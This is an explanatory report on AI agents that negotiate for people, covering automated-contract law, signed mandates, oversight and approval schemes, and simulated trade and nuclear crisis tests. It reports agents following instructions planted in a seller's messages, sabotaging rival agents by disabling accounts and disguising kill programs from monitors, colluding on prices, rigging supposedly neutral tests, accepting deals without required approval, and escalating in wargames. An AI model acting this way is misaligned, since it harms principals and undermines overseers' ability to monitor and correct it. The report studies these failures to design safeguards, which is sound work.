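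The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, as a text that countries can enact. By default, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them. Under an optional article, the counterpart can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if the counterpart knew or should have known this. The article would probably protect the user of an agent that paid $900 for a $60 bicycle after the seller planted instructions in his messages. It probably would not if the agent paid $130, since nothing about that price would alert an honest seller.

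Courts have had few chances to apply agency law to language models. South and colleagues discuss a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its site. They still consider it uncertain how agency law will adapt to systems that act more independently. Principals would be unwise to assume that a private instruction to their software will release them from a deal.

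### The Financial Times report

Rules on contract formation exist, but there is little to guide how AI agents should behave while they bargain. Anthropic overstated the gap when it wrote in April 2026, after its Project Deal experiment, that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet".

Six months later, the company was reportedly working on the problem. *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals*, an October 2026 Financial Times article, drew on people familiar with the company's thinking. According to NDTV Profit's account of the article, Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers represent a client while respecting fair outcomes. It wanted "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It was also considering how often an agent should ask its user for guidance, and how an agent can judge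 whether other AI systems are reliable without becoming increasingly suspicious.

Anthropic explored using a digitally signed document to verify the user's instructions, the agent's objectives and the rules it must follow, according to one person close to the company cited by Realtid. Realtid compares the document to a power of attorney. Anthropic declined to comment, so this is evidence of what the company was exploring, not of a product or a settled policy.

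### Signed mandates

Other organizations have gone further with signed mandates. In South and colleagues' design, the principal signs a *delegation token*, a digital record that refers to her verified identity and a separate identity for the agent. The token sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and it can include a link for checking whether she has revoked it. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people give one online service limited access to another.

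*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that a service can tell them apart from the start. A seller who receives such a token can confirm whom the agent represents, which is often impossible now because many agents log in as their users.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is narrower and closer to practical use. Under the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase without the buyer present works as follows:

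1. The agent drafts two *open* mandates. The Checkout Mandate describes what the buyer wants, and the Payment Mandate sets conditions on how she will pay.
2. She approves both on a screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved.
3. The agent finds a bicycle, and the shop signs a record of the finished checkout.
4. The agent signs *closed* mandates for that checkout. They contain a code calculated from the shop's record, which would no longer match if anyone changed the price or the item.
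5. The shop checks the purchase against the buyer's conditions, and the company that holds her card details checks the payment. Both must use deterministic code for this.

The agent may not present a second open mandate until it receives a rejection of the first. This rule is meant to stop it from buying two bicycles on one authorization. The specification does not cover the haggling, which happens before these checks, or delegation from one shopping agent to another.

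| | South and colleagues | AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the principal authorizes | An identified agent to act for her within a stated scope | A purchase and a payment that meet her conditions |
| Who checks | The service or agent on the other side | The merchant and the companies that handle the payment |
| Tasks | Any, including contract negotiation | Purchases that end in a checkout |
| Status | Research proposal | Published specification, version 0.2 |

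Either system can prove that the principal authorized something. Neither can prove that she understood it or that her agent bargained well.

AP2 is still changing. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that Google released version 0.2 on April 28, 2026, and added support for purchases made without the user present. In *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google announced that it was giving the protocol to the alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, writes that Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a related system for proving what a user approved.

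EMVCo, the card industry's technical body, has its own framework. Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* reports that EMVCo invited comments on it until September 30. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give the participants in a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorized, and that EMVCo was still developing it in October. A buyer can't yet rely on any one of these mandates being accepted everywhere.

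### Limits on purchasing agents

Large companies already let software negotiate with their suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, and reports that such agents make more binding contracts than any human team could handle, while the rules for governing them still lag behind.

Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June 2026, lets a business limit what its agent may buy and how much it may spend. The business issues credentials to the agent, and the system enforces the limits when the agent pays and records each transaction. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services this way. The description comes from the companies involved, and a completed purchase shows that the system can work but not how often it would block a bad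 purchase.

The independent evidence closest to procurement comes from simulations. Zhang and colleagues' test with fulfilment costs and overheads suggests that a company should calculate the limit for each item before the agent starts negotiating.

A supplier's agent could stay above its minimum price in every deal and still lose a lot of money. Stanford HAI reports that weaker seller agents lost up to 14% in profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, said he would not trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase.

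### Whether the counterpart should see the mandate

A seller has good reason to ask for proof of the agent's authority, because he wants to know that it represents a real buyer who will honour the deal. The proof also benefits the buyer, since a seller who has seen her conditions can't reasonably believe that the agent may ignore them.

TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic studia le regole per gli agenti AI che negoziano per te* suggests that agents could check each other's mandates and learn the other side's exact limits. Revealing price limits would be a mistake, because a seller who knows the most a buyer can pay can ask for that amount.

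AP2 reduces this problem by requiring the agent to reveal only the conditions that each check needs. According to the AP2 documentation, the merchant receives the Checkout Mandate, and the companies that handle the payment receive the Payment Mandate. So the buyer would do better to put her price ceiling in the Payment Mandate.

The separation is imperfect because one company may be both merchant and payment processor. Although the checks take place after the price is settled, a shop that saw the ceiling could still reject a $75 checkout and quote $95 for the next one.

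The buyer could prove her agent's authority without revealing the ceiling by having her own checking program sign each offer that it passes, and by stating in the part of the mandate she shows the seller that unsigned offers do not bind her. From a signed offer of $75, the seller learns only that she will pay at least $75, which he would know from the offer anyway. He should also find it hard to claim that he relied on an unsigned offer of $130. The program must sign only offers that the agent means to make, because a seller who could submit his own prices for approval would soon find the ceiling.

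A principal may want the seller to see a limit. As in the earlier bluffing example, she can gain if he believes she can't go above $70. A signed mandate with that ceiling makes the claim true and lets him verify it. But the easier it is for her to replace the mandate, the less convincing it is. A seller who knows she can sign a new one in a minute may well hold out for $90.

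## When the agent should consult its principal, and how its work is checked

Even with a carefully written mandate, some offers will fall outside it, and the agent can still make a bad deal within it. In the French news report *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Loupia (2026) expects that agents may soon haggle over a used bicycle without consulting the buyer. Whether they should consult her depends on what she could correct if they did.

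The principal can take part at several points. In *consultation*, the agent asks her something during the talks. This is a form of *escalation*, which means handing a decision back to the principal during a negotiation. With *approval before signing*, the agent brings her the final terms before accepting them. With *ratification*, the two agents agree on terms that are not binding until she confirms them. In *live monitoring*, a person or program follows the talks and can stop them. An *audit* examines negotiations that have finished.

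| Form of oversight | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A preference the agent knows it is unsure about | Mistakes the agent is confident about |
| Approval before signing | Terms she dislikes | Better terms the agent never sought |
| Ratification | Terms she dislikes, once the other side has said yes | Better terms the agent never sought |
| Live monitoring | Lies, threats and leaked limits | Weak bargaining in polite messages |
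| Audit | Patterns across many deals, such as steady overpaying | Anything that somebody has to stop in time |

An agent that wrongly breaks off talks gives its principal nothing to approve, so only monitoring or an audit would reveal the lost deal. Some misconduct also leaves no trace in the agents' messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with identical costs sold goods. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. A monitor that reads messages could catch the agreement, but only a comparison of prices would reveal the matching.

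### Deciding whether to ask

An employer offers a job seeker's agent one last concession, either $2,000 more salary or a day of remote work each week. The remote day is worth either $0 or $6,000 to her, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. Without asking her, the agent should take the remote day, which is worth $3,000 on average. If it asks, it can take the remote day when she values it and the salary when she doesn't, for an average of $4,000. Asking is therefore worth up to $1,000, and under Baarslag and Kaisers' rule for questioning principals, the agent should ask if it costs less than that.

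Asking takes her time and risks making the employer lose patience. With a 10% chance that he withdraws both concessions while the agent waits, asking still earns $3,600 on average. Asking stops being worthwhile once that chance exceeds 25%. If the employer might withdraw the whole job, and the job is worth another $20,000 to her, the agent should ask only if the chance of withdrawal is below about 4%.

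Some information takes less effort to get. Baarslag and Kaisers count any step that yields information from the user as a query, including a button press or a request for her location. An agent that can see how far she lives from the office may not need to ask about the remote day.

Consulting the principal during the search also saves them from answering questions about offers that never arrive. Asking about a rare bicycle is worth about 48 cents at the start of the search, but $24 once the agent has found one and the seller is willing to wait.

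The $1,000 figure assumes that the job seeker can't change the agent's choice later. If she could swap the remote day for the raise after a month, at a cost of $200 in lost pay and trouble, a wrong guess would cost her $200 instead of $2,000. Asking her would then be worth only $100, and the agent might as well choose and tell her afterwards.

Irreversible terms can make a question valuable even when the agent is fairly sure of the answer. Suppose the employer offers a $2,000 bonus if she agrees not to join a competitor for two years after she leaves. The agent is 95% sure that she doesn't care, but if she does, the clause will cost her $30,000. Signing without asking gains $500 on average, so an agent that maximises expected surplus would sign. Asking first raises the average to $1,900, so the question is worth $1,400, more than the one about the remote day.

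These calculations use the agent's own probabilities, so an overconfident agent asks its principal too few questions. If it is 99% sure about the clause when it should be 95% sure, it values the question at $280 instead of $1,400. When it doesn't ask, it also misses the answer that would correct it. Suppose the job seeker's agent is right about the remote day only 61% of the time, as Project Swap's agents were about pairs of books, but treats its guess as certain. It will skip a question worth $780.

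The agent's record of past guesses is a better source of probabilities. If its principal has confirmed only 80% of the guesses it rated at 95%, it should use 80% for such guesses. It should also occasionally ask her when it is nearly certain, so that the record covers those cases too. A fixed rule is safer for irreversible terms. The principal can require the agent to bring her every non-compete clause and every commitment longer than a year, however confident it is.

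The list of such terms has to be short, because agents can easily use up all of a person's attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at the company was spent waiting for human input. In a negotiation, a wait like that gives the employer time to hire someone else.

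Agents that share a principal should therefore compete for her attention. If she will answer ten questions a day and her agents have forty, they should send the ten that are worth most after allowing for the time and effort of asking. Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for agents to depend on how users weigh decision quality against effort saved, and an agent that needs approval at every step saves little effort. In Project Deal, where agents did not seek their principals' approval, 46% of those Anthropic asked said they would pay for such an agent.

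### Whether human approval makes delegation safe

The case for relying on a final human decision has three premises:

1. The principal reads the terms.
2. She can judge them.
3. She can still refuse them.

A principal can stop any deal she would regret if she reads every deal carefully, recognises the bad ones, and is free to refuse them. But if, to use invented figures, she reads 60% of her deals carefully, recognises half of the bad ones she reads, and is free to refuse 90% of those, she stops only 27% of the bad deals, even though none of the three figures is especially low.

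Judging by the workload at Anthropic, someone with many agents probably wouldn't read every set of terms. But those figures only measure how much there is to read, and there is little direct evidence on how carefully people approve deals made by agents. People will probably take less care as agents improve, because reading each deal will save them less money. If one deal in 20 is bad and costs the principal $50, reading a deal saves her at most $2.50 on average. If only one in 100 is bad, reading saves at most 50 cents. At some point it would make sense for her to stop reading, and then she wouldn't notice if an update made the agent worse.

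Project Deal gives reason to doubt that a principal could judge a deal's terms even if she read them. Claude Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 in one run, while the weaker Claude Haiku sold the same ruby for $35 in another. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, but they never had to approve a deal and might be more careful if they did. Even a careful seller who saw only the $35 price would need other evidence to know that the ruby could have sold for more.

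It is much easier to tell whether a deal suits one's own needs. A moment's attention would have prevented Project Deal's duplicate snowboard.

The right to refuse a deal helps only when refusing is better than accepting. Suppose the job seeker would accept $80,000, the employer would pay $92,000, and her agent brings back an offer of $82,000. If her only alternative is no job, she should approve it, even though a better agent might have won her up to $10,000 more. Her veto protects her reservation value but not the surplus she could have had above it. A program can often protect the reservation value without interrupting her.

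A job seeker may find it harder to refuse an offer if her agent consults her late. She may have already turned down another job. If the agent has accepted the offer and the employer could reasonably believe it was free to do so, the deal may already bind her. The agent should tell the employer at the start of the talks that it needs her approval.

### Giving the principal something to compare

The easiest way to help a principal judge a deal is to show her what the agent turned down. A note that it chose the remote day over $2,000 would let the job seeker correct a wrong guess in seconds. Ordinary software should compile the list from the message log, because an agent that misunderstood her might also leave out the alternative she wanted. But the log contains only offers that somebody made, so the list can't show her a better price that nobody proposed. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby and a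 buyer talked it down, whereas Opus asked $60 and several buyers bid it up to $65, a price that would not have appeared in Haiku's log.

Rerunning the negotiation with another agent can reveal what the original agent never sought. In Project Swap, Anthropic could rerun every trading floor dozens of times because software represented everyone. A real employer won't repeat the talks for an auditor, who therefore needs a simulated employer, and the comparison is only as accurate as the simulation. A single rerun is also weak evidence. If the salaries an agent obtains have a standard deviation of $3,000, it takes 36 reruns to reduce the standard error of the average to $500.

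An agent that checks the negotiator's work should use a different model. Anthropic found that copies of the same model often make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Two copies might accept the same low salary and appear to confirm each other's judgment.

A panel of reviewing agents can choose wrongly even when its members together have the facts they need. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. So if only one reviewer knows about the job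 seeker's long commute, that reviewer could fail to change the panel's verdict.

An auditor can also score a deal against preferences that the principal recorded beforehand. Suppose the job seeker ranks ten possible packages before the talks, and the list stays sealed. If, according to the log, the agent turned down her second choice and then accepted her seventh, it either misunderstood her or failed to act on what it knew. Because the ranking is sealed, neither she nor the agent can change it to fit the result.

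For an important deal, the principal should give the agent her ranked list. A sealed list is more useful as an occasional check, perhaps in one negotiation out of fifty, on how well the agent understands her from conversation alone. Her ranking could still go out of date if she learns something during the talks.

### Certification and a test of understanding

Project Swap's researchers also considered rules for approving agents before use. According to Realtid, they compared agents with human representatives. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients.

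A certificate could cover how well a model bargains and whether it keeps to its limits. The certifier would need to test a model only once for all its users, so it could run thousands of simulated negotiations. These should include tough opponents, because how well a model keeps to its limits depends on its counterpart. The certificate should lapse when the developer changes the model. The stockbroker's duty would be harder to copy, because one person's salary has no quoted market price to check the result against, as a share does. Rerunning the negotiation with other agents may be the closest substitute for that price.

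The test of understanding is specific to each principal, and her patience limits its length. If she ranks ten items, an agent that guessed at random would match at least 27 of the 45 pairs about 24% of the time, so 60%, the typical Project Swap result, would be a poor pass mark. Raising the pass mark to 33 pairs would cut the guesser's chance of passing to less than 4%, but the typical Project Swap agent would fail too. A longer list would distinguish that agent from a guesser more reliably, but few people would rank forty books to get one.

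### How the need for approval affects the talks

A veto can improve the terms a principal is offered. Suppose the employer would pay up to $92,000 and makes one final offer. If the agent can accept without the job seeker's approval, and he knows it would accept $80,000, he offers $80,000. If she has to approve the deal, he may think there is only a 40% chance that she would accept $80,000 but be certain that she would accept $86,000. Offering $80,000 would then gain him $4,800 on average, and offering $86,000 would gain him $6,000, so he offers $86,000.

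The principal gains from her veto because the employer finds her harder to predict than her software agent. If he knew that she, like the agent, would accept $80,000, the veto would not help her bargain. She would do best to keep the power to reject a deal, but let the employer see that she has given up the power to accept offers her agent has refused, because being able to accept them would undermine a tough agent.

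The need for approval can also lead to delay and a second round of haggling. An employer who expects the job seeker to demand another $2,000 at the end has a reason to offer her agent $2,000 less. If his provisional acceptance binds him while she decides, she can use the time to look for a better job, so he will probably want a short deadline or the same freedom to withdraw. A workable arrangement might give her one day to accept or reject the deal as it stands.

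Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), the technology company's account of its own demonstration, describes a system in which the buyer gives approval just before payment. The buyer's side gives a program called an arbiter a private spending ceiling, and the sellers' systems submit sealed bids. The arbiter sets each price halfway between the seller's minimum and the lower of the buyer's ceiling and the catalogue price. With a minimum of $910, a ceiling of $1,000 and a catalogue price of $1,050, the price is $955. In one example, the arbiter returns three offers for a trip, and the system places a hold on the buyer's money only after she approves one.

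Letting the parties refuse an offer without penalty could undermine this design. A buyer who knows the formula can work out from the $955 offer that the seller's minimum is $910. Unless the arbiter restricts second attempts, she can refuse the offer, submit a new ceiling of $910 and save $45.

### When agents have conflicting instructions

Consultation works only if an agent recognises when it should stop. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with a coding task. Three copies of the same model had four hours to translate one shared program into another programming language. Each was told to use a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Their goals were incompatible and they had to work out how to deal with one another, although they had no price to settle.

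All the models soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging those agents. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes. Some disguised these programs with harmless-sounding names, which could also mislead a person monitoring the system.

How the conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. But the request often came late. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent ended the conflict by force and only later agreed to a truce. Real users would have wanted to know about the conflicting orders before the sabotage started.

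A truce can also fail a principal. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favor Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. A buyer's agent would make a similar mistake if it let a test designed by the seller's agent decide the price. Agents can usefully propose such tests, but each principal should decide whether to be bound by them.

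Asking for human help also requires a human with the authority to settle the matter. Inside a company, a manager can settle a question such as which programming language to use. A buyer and a seller have no common manager, so each agent can turn only to its own principal, and the two principals may have to negotiate with each other after all.

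## Settlements, treaties and other high-stakes negotiations

If the bicycle buyer's agent overpays, the buyer loses perhaps $40 and can sell the bicycle again. A lawsuit, a trade treaty or a border dispute can differ from her purchase in four ways: one side may face a loss too large to absorb, the deal may be irreversible, it may bind people who did not choose the agent, and one side may threaten to do something that would harm both. These features can occur separately. A house purchase is large and hard to reverse but binds few outsiders, while a one-year import quota is easy to reverse but binds thousands of firms.

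### Where expected surplus and audits fall short

Suppose a car hits the buyer on her new bicycle, and she sues the driver. *AI and the law* (2024), an economic analysis, sets out the standard model of when such a case should settle:

she accepts a settlement S if S ≥ P₁J − C₁

he pays it if S ≤ P₂J + C₂

Suppose a court would award a plaintiff $500,000 if she won, and a trial would cost each side $50,000. If both sides put her chance of winning at 60%, they both prefer any settlement between $250,000 (her expected award minus her costs) and $350,000 (the defendant's expected payment plus his costs) to a trial. But if her agent puts her chance at 80% and his puts it at 50%, she demands at least $350,000, he pays at most $300,000, and they go to trial.

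Suppose again that both estimates are 60%, and the driver's insurer makes her a final offer of $240,000. An agent that maximises expected surplus would reject it, because a trial is worth $250,000 to her on average. But losing would cost her all $50,000 of her savings. If her satisfaction is the square root of her total wealth, she should take anything above $130,000. The agent could maximise her expected satisfaction instead, but few people can say in advance how much worse ruin would be than a poor settlement. An audit wouldn't reveal much, since she will probably have only one such case in her life, and a sensible decision can still end in a lost trial.

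A settlement normally ends the claim for good. If a claimant's doctors find a year later that she needs another $300,000 of treatment, she cannot go back to the insurer. An estimate of expected surplus can include that risk, but only if the agent considers it. If the agent overlooks it, an audit would come too late to correct the omission.

Some deals mostly affect people outside the talks. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that people harmed by a state's mistakes may be unable to hold it to account or move elsewhere. Their example is failed mediation that creates a refugee crisis and burdens countries far from the original dispute. An agent that maximises one government's surplus counts those burdens only if the government does, and the same is true of an auditor who works for that government.

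Overconfidence is especially expensive when an agent makes threats. Suppose a government's agent threatens tariffs. If the other country yields, the government gains $100 million at that country's expense. If not, the tariffs cost the government $300 million and the other country $500 million. An agent that puts the chance of yielding at 80% will make the threat, because it expects its government to gain $20 million on average. At those odds, the other country loses $180 million on average. But if the true chance is 25%, the government loses $200 million on average. It may also find the threat hard to withdraw, because a threat that is easy to withdraw isn't credible.

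A milder version of this occurs in lawsuits. In the settlement model, a plaintiff who can raise the defendant's trial costs by $40,000 also raises the most he would pay to settle by the same amount, even if her claim has no merit. *LegalSim* (2025) describes a simulation that rewards agents for increasing the opponent's costs, creating time pressure or forcing a settlement in a weak case, although a program checks each move against procedural rules.

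### How clients control their lawyers

Lawyers have long negotiated high-stakes deals for clients. Under Rule 1.2(a), quoted in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), the client decides whether to settle. The lawyer must also follow the client's objectives and consult the client about how to pursue them.

Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to keep the client reasonably informed and to explain enough for her to make informed decisions. Under an official comment, a lawyer who receives a settlement offer must promptly tell the client what it contains, unless she has already said that such an offer is acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to decide. The injured cyclist could therefore tell her lawyer to accept anything above $300,000, refuse anything below $130,000, and ask her about the rest. She still keeps the final say.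 A comment in the Texas rules, published in *Client-Lawyer Relationship*, bars lawyers from asking a client to surrender the right to settle.

American law adds a safeguard for people who did not choose the lawyer. In a federal class action, where a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many, a judge must find the settlement fair, reasonable and adequate before it binds the others.

Software can follow most of these rules. It can pass on every offer in the middle range, record the ones it refuses, and explain each in plain language. But the rules work partly because a lawyer who hides an offer can lose the licence to practise, a penalty that can't apply to software. If a lawyer uses the software, the lawyer can still be held responsible. A client who uses it directly has, at best, a claim against the developer.

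### How governments control their negotiators

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, covers the same problem between states. A treaty typically passes through these steps:

1. The government issues *full powers*, a document naming the person who may negotiate, settle the text or consent to it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers need no such document.
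2. The negotiators agree on a text and sign it. A signature can bind the state at once if the states so intend. A signature *ad referendum* counts as a full signature only if the state later confirms it.
3. If the treaty requires ratification, the state is not bound until it ratifies, often after a vote in its legislature. Meanwhile it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

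If someone with no authority agrees to a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. But suppose a government privately tells a negotiator with full powers to accept no fishing quota below 40,000 tonnes, and he consents to 30,000. Under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the government cannot use that instruction to escape the treaty unless it told the other states about the restriction before he consented. Article 46 similarly prevents a state from relying on a violation of its own rules about who may conclude treaties, unless the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

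The signed mandates that companies are developing for software closely resemble full powers, the documents that authorize a person to represent a state in making a treaty. A program can also mark every agreement as provisional, as a diplomat does by signing ad referendum. Article 47 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties suggests that a principal should disclose limits on its negotiator's authority to bind it. The government can keep its 40,000-tonne minimum secret but announce that nothing binds it without the minister's signature. The minister can then reject any bad term, including ones the government did not foresee.

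Some safeguards in treaty negotiations depend on the negotiator being human and are hard to replace. A government can recall, dismiss or prosecute a diplomat who ignores instructions, which gives the other side some reason to trust the diplomat's word. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets a state escape a treaty if its representative was bribed or coerced. It has no equivalent rule for when the other side plants instructions in a message to a state's language model, so the deceived state would have to argue fraud or error.

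### What the tests have found

Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 for work on evaluating AI in foreign policy. They found 12 relevant papers, seven of which used stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy. The public evidence is thin, though the screening relied on titles and abstracts and could not include classified work.

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) is the most useful recent test of treaty-like bargaining. Six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and shares of trade once a year for five years. An agreement remains provisional until a program has checked its terms and both countries have signed. The simulation then calculates how much trade actually takes place. If an exporter can supply 100 units but has promised 60 to one country and 90 to another with equal priority, the first receives 40 and the second receives 60.

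In simulated trade wars, a language model told to reason step by step reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1 on an index that combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and critical supplies. An agent that also learned from the results of earlier deals scored 68.8. Its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 successive simulations, while a version that carried no lessons from one simulation to the next reached 65.2. Kong and colleagues chose the index's weights themselves, and the economies are synthetic. The larger problem is that a real government can't repeat the same trade war 20 times to learn how to negotiate it.

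Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Across 21 games and 329 turns, each side publicly announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice for that turn. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

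Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes. In the tariff example, the government needed the other country to yield more than 75% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of the games with a deadline, but in only 17% of those without one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

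These games do not predict how a government would act on a model's advice. The models had no human opponents, Payne gave some of the leaders risk-tolerant or unpredictable personalities, and developers have since released newer models. Still, the complete absence of concessions is evidence against expecting a language model to negotiate cautiously by default. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts an older wargame with a similar result. Eight simulated countries chose among 27 actions over 14 days, and none of the models de-escalated.

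Several newer test beds cover diplomacy and legal mediation. In one task from *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a model plays France, which has only four units left, and has to persuade a hostile alliance to change its mind. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the tactics of people and models in the same game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute between the United States and Denmark over Greenland to test whether models coerce an ally and whether Russia's presence changes their behavior. In law, *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) gives a simulated mediator and the disputants up to five rounds of bargaining, and legal experts help check the results. Such settings make comparison easier, but the parties to a real negotiation can change the rules or bring in somebody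 new, which is not possible in a board game with fixed rules and a known set of moves.

### Five ways to limit an agent's power

| Proposal | What the software may do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Research, draft and suggest offers | People may follow bad advice |
| Human approval of every commitment | Negotiate provisional terms | A threat does its damage before anyone approves a deal |
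| No delegated threats | Make offers, refuse them and leave | Bad terms can still get through |
| Separate agents check the terms | Propose terms for the others to test | The checkers may share a blind spot |
| Staged authority | Take on more as its record improves | A good record at low stakes may not carry over |

Pozniak and Sania favor a version of *advice only*. They would divide foreign-policy work into limited tasks, such as finding risky clauses in a draft or listing options, and return responsibility to a person at each point. Checking whether a model cited its evidence faithfully is much easier than checking whether it "solved" a dispute. However, an adviser that never suggests concessions could still push a tired minister towards war.

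Requiring the principal to approve every commitment follows the rule for lawyers, but it fails if the agent can skip that step. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models on simulated consumer disputes with insurers, landlords, hospitals and others. Each agent could accept good offers on its own, but had to ask about middling ones and refuse those below a limit. Depending on the model, agents accepted an offer or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. Across all models, 48% of agreements breached at least one duty to the principal.

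Liu's models ran with little or no extended reasoning, so stronger models may do better. A simple rule-based program chose the right outcome without a breach in 92% of cases, though Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios worked. Price limits and approval are both safer outside the model's control, for example if only the principal has the key that signs a deal. But on the one model where Liu tried it, a guard written in code did not substantially raise the share of fully faithful results. Approval also can't help much if the principal is too busy to read the deal before signing it.

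A ban on threats by the agent would need a workable definition of a threat. The agent could still say that it will walk away or, in a lawsuit, that its side will go to trial, since these are what happens without a deal. The ban should cover any other harm that the agent says its side will inflict unless the counterpart gives way. In practice, the principal could list the consequences that the agent may mention and keep all others for herself. A counterpart can bully an agent that never threatens, but the principal can still respond, and the delay while she decides may be useful.

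The ban should also cover automatic commitments, even those nobody intends as threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If each locks in its demand before it can verify what the other has done, conflict follows, although it was neither system's goal. The Center, which studies catastrophic conflict between AI systems, hopes to promote safe Pareto improvements, such as surrogate goals that make a failed negotiation less destructive. Its earlier agenda, Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), drew on international relations and game theory for the same purpose.

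The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, is paying for work on measuring how well AI systems can coerce others. This is difficult because some of the same abilities, such as making commitments credible, also help agents cooperate. The foundation's seminar listed for November 5, 2026 is about how well agents persuade, deceive and coerce each other. A reliable measure would make a ban on threats easier to enforce, but an agent that scores low in a test might still make threats when the stakes are higher. The foundation has also given Harvard University $213,707 for a project on AI in humanitarian crisis negotiation.

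Separate checking agents work best on narrow questions. In TradeWar, a program rejects impossible terms, but an agreement can pass that check and still fail because the exporter has promised too much to others. A second model could look for that problem if it had data on the exporter's capacity. It should come from a different developer, since Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allied governments that depend on the same few vendors could all fail in the same way.

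Staged authority, in which an agent handles small negotiations before large ones, seems the most natural proposal, since people also earn trust with small jobs. But it requires a lot of evidence. If an agent completes n independent negotiations without a disaster, one can be 95% confident that its disaster rate is below roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 clean negotiations, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. The practice cases also have to resemble the real ones, because an agent's behavior can change as conflict increases. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels it went further than announced 70% of the time.

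For treaties and crises, it seems best to let software do the research and drafting while people make every commitment and threat. People can safely delegate more in an ordinary injury claim. The cyclist could let an agent haggle within her limits, as long as she signs the release herself.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. The article does not generally require them to approve each action, so it is less strict than the lawyers' rule on settlement.

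The Act's scope depends on how people use a system, not on how much is at stake in a particular deal. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping a court research and apply the law, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. A mediator's software might qualify, but the cyclist's settlement agent probably would not. An employer's agent that decides the terms of people's jobs could fall under a separate entry on employment. Treaty negotiation is not on the list, and the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

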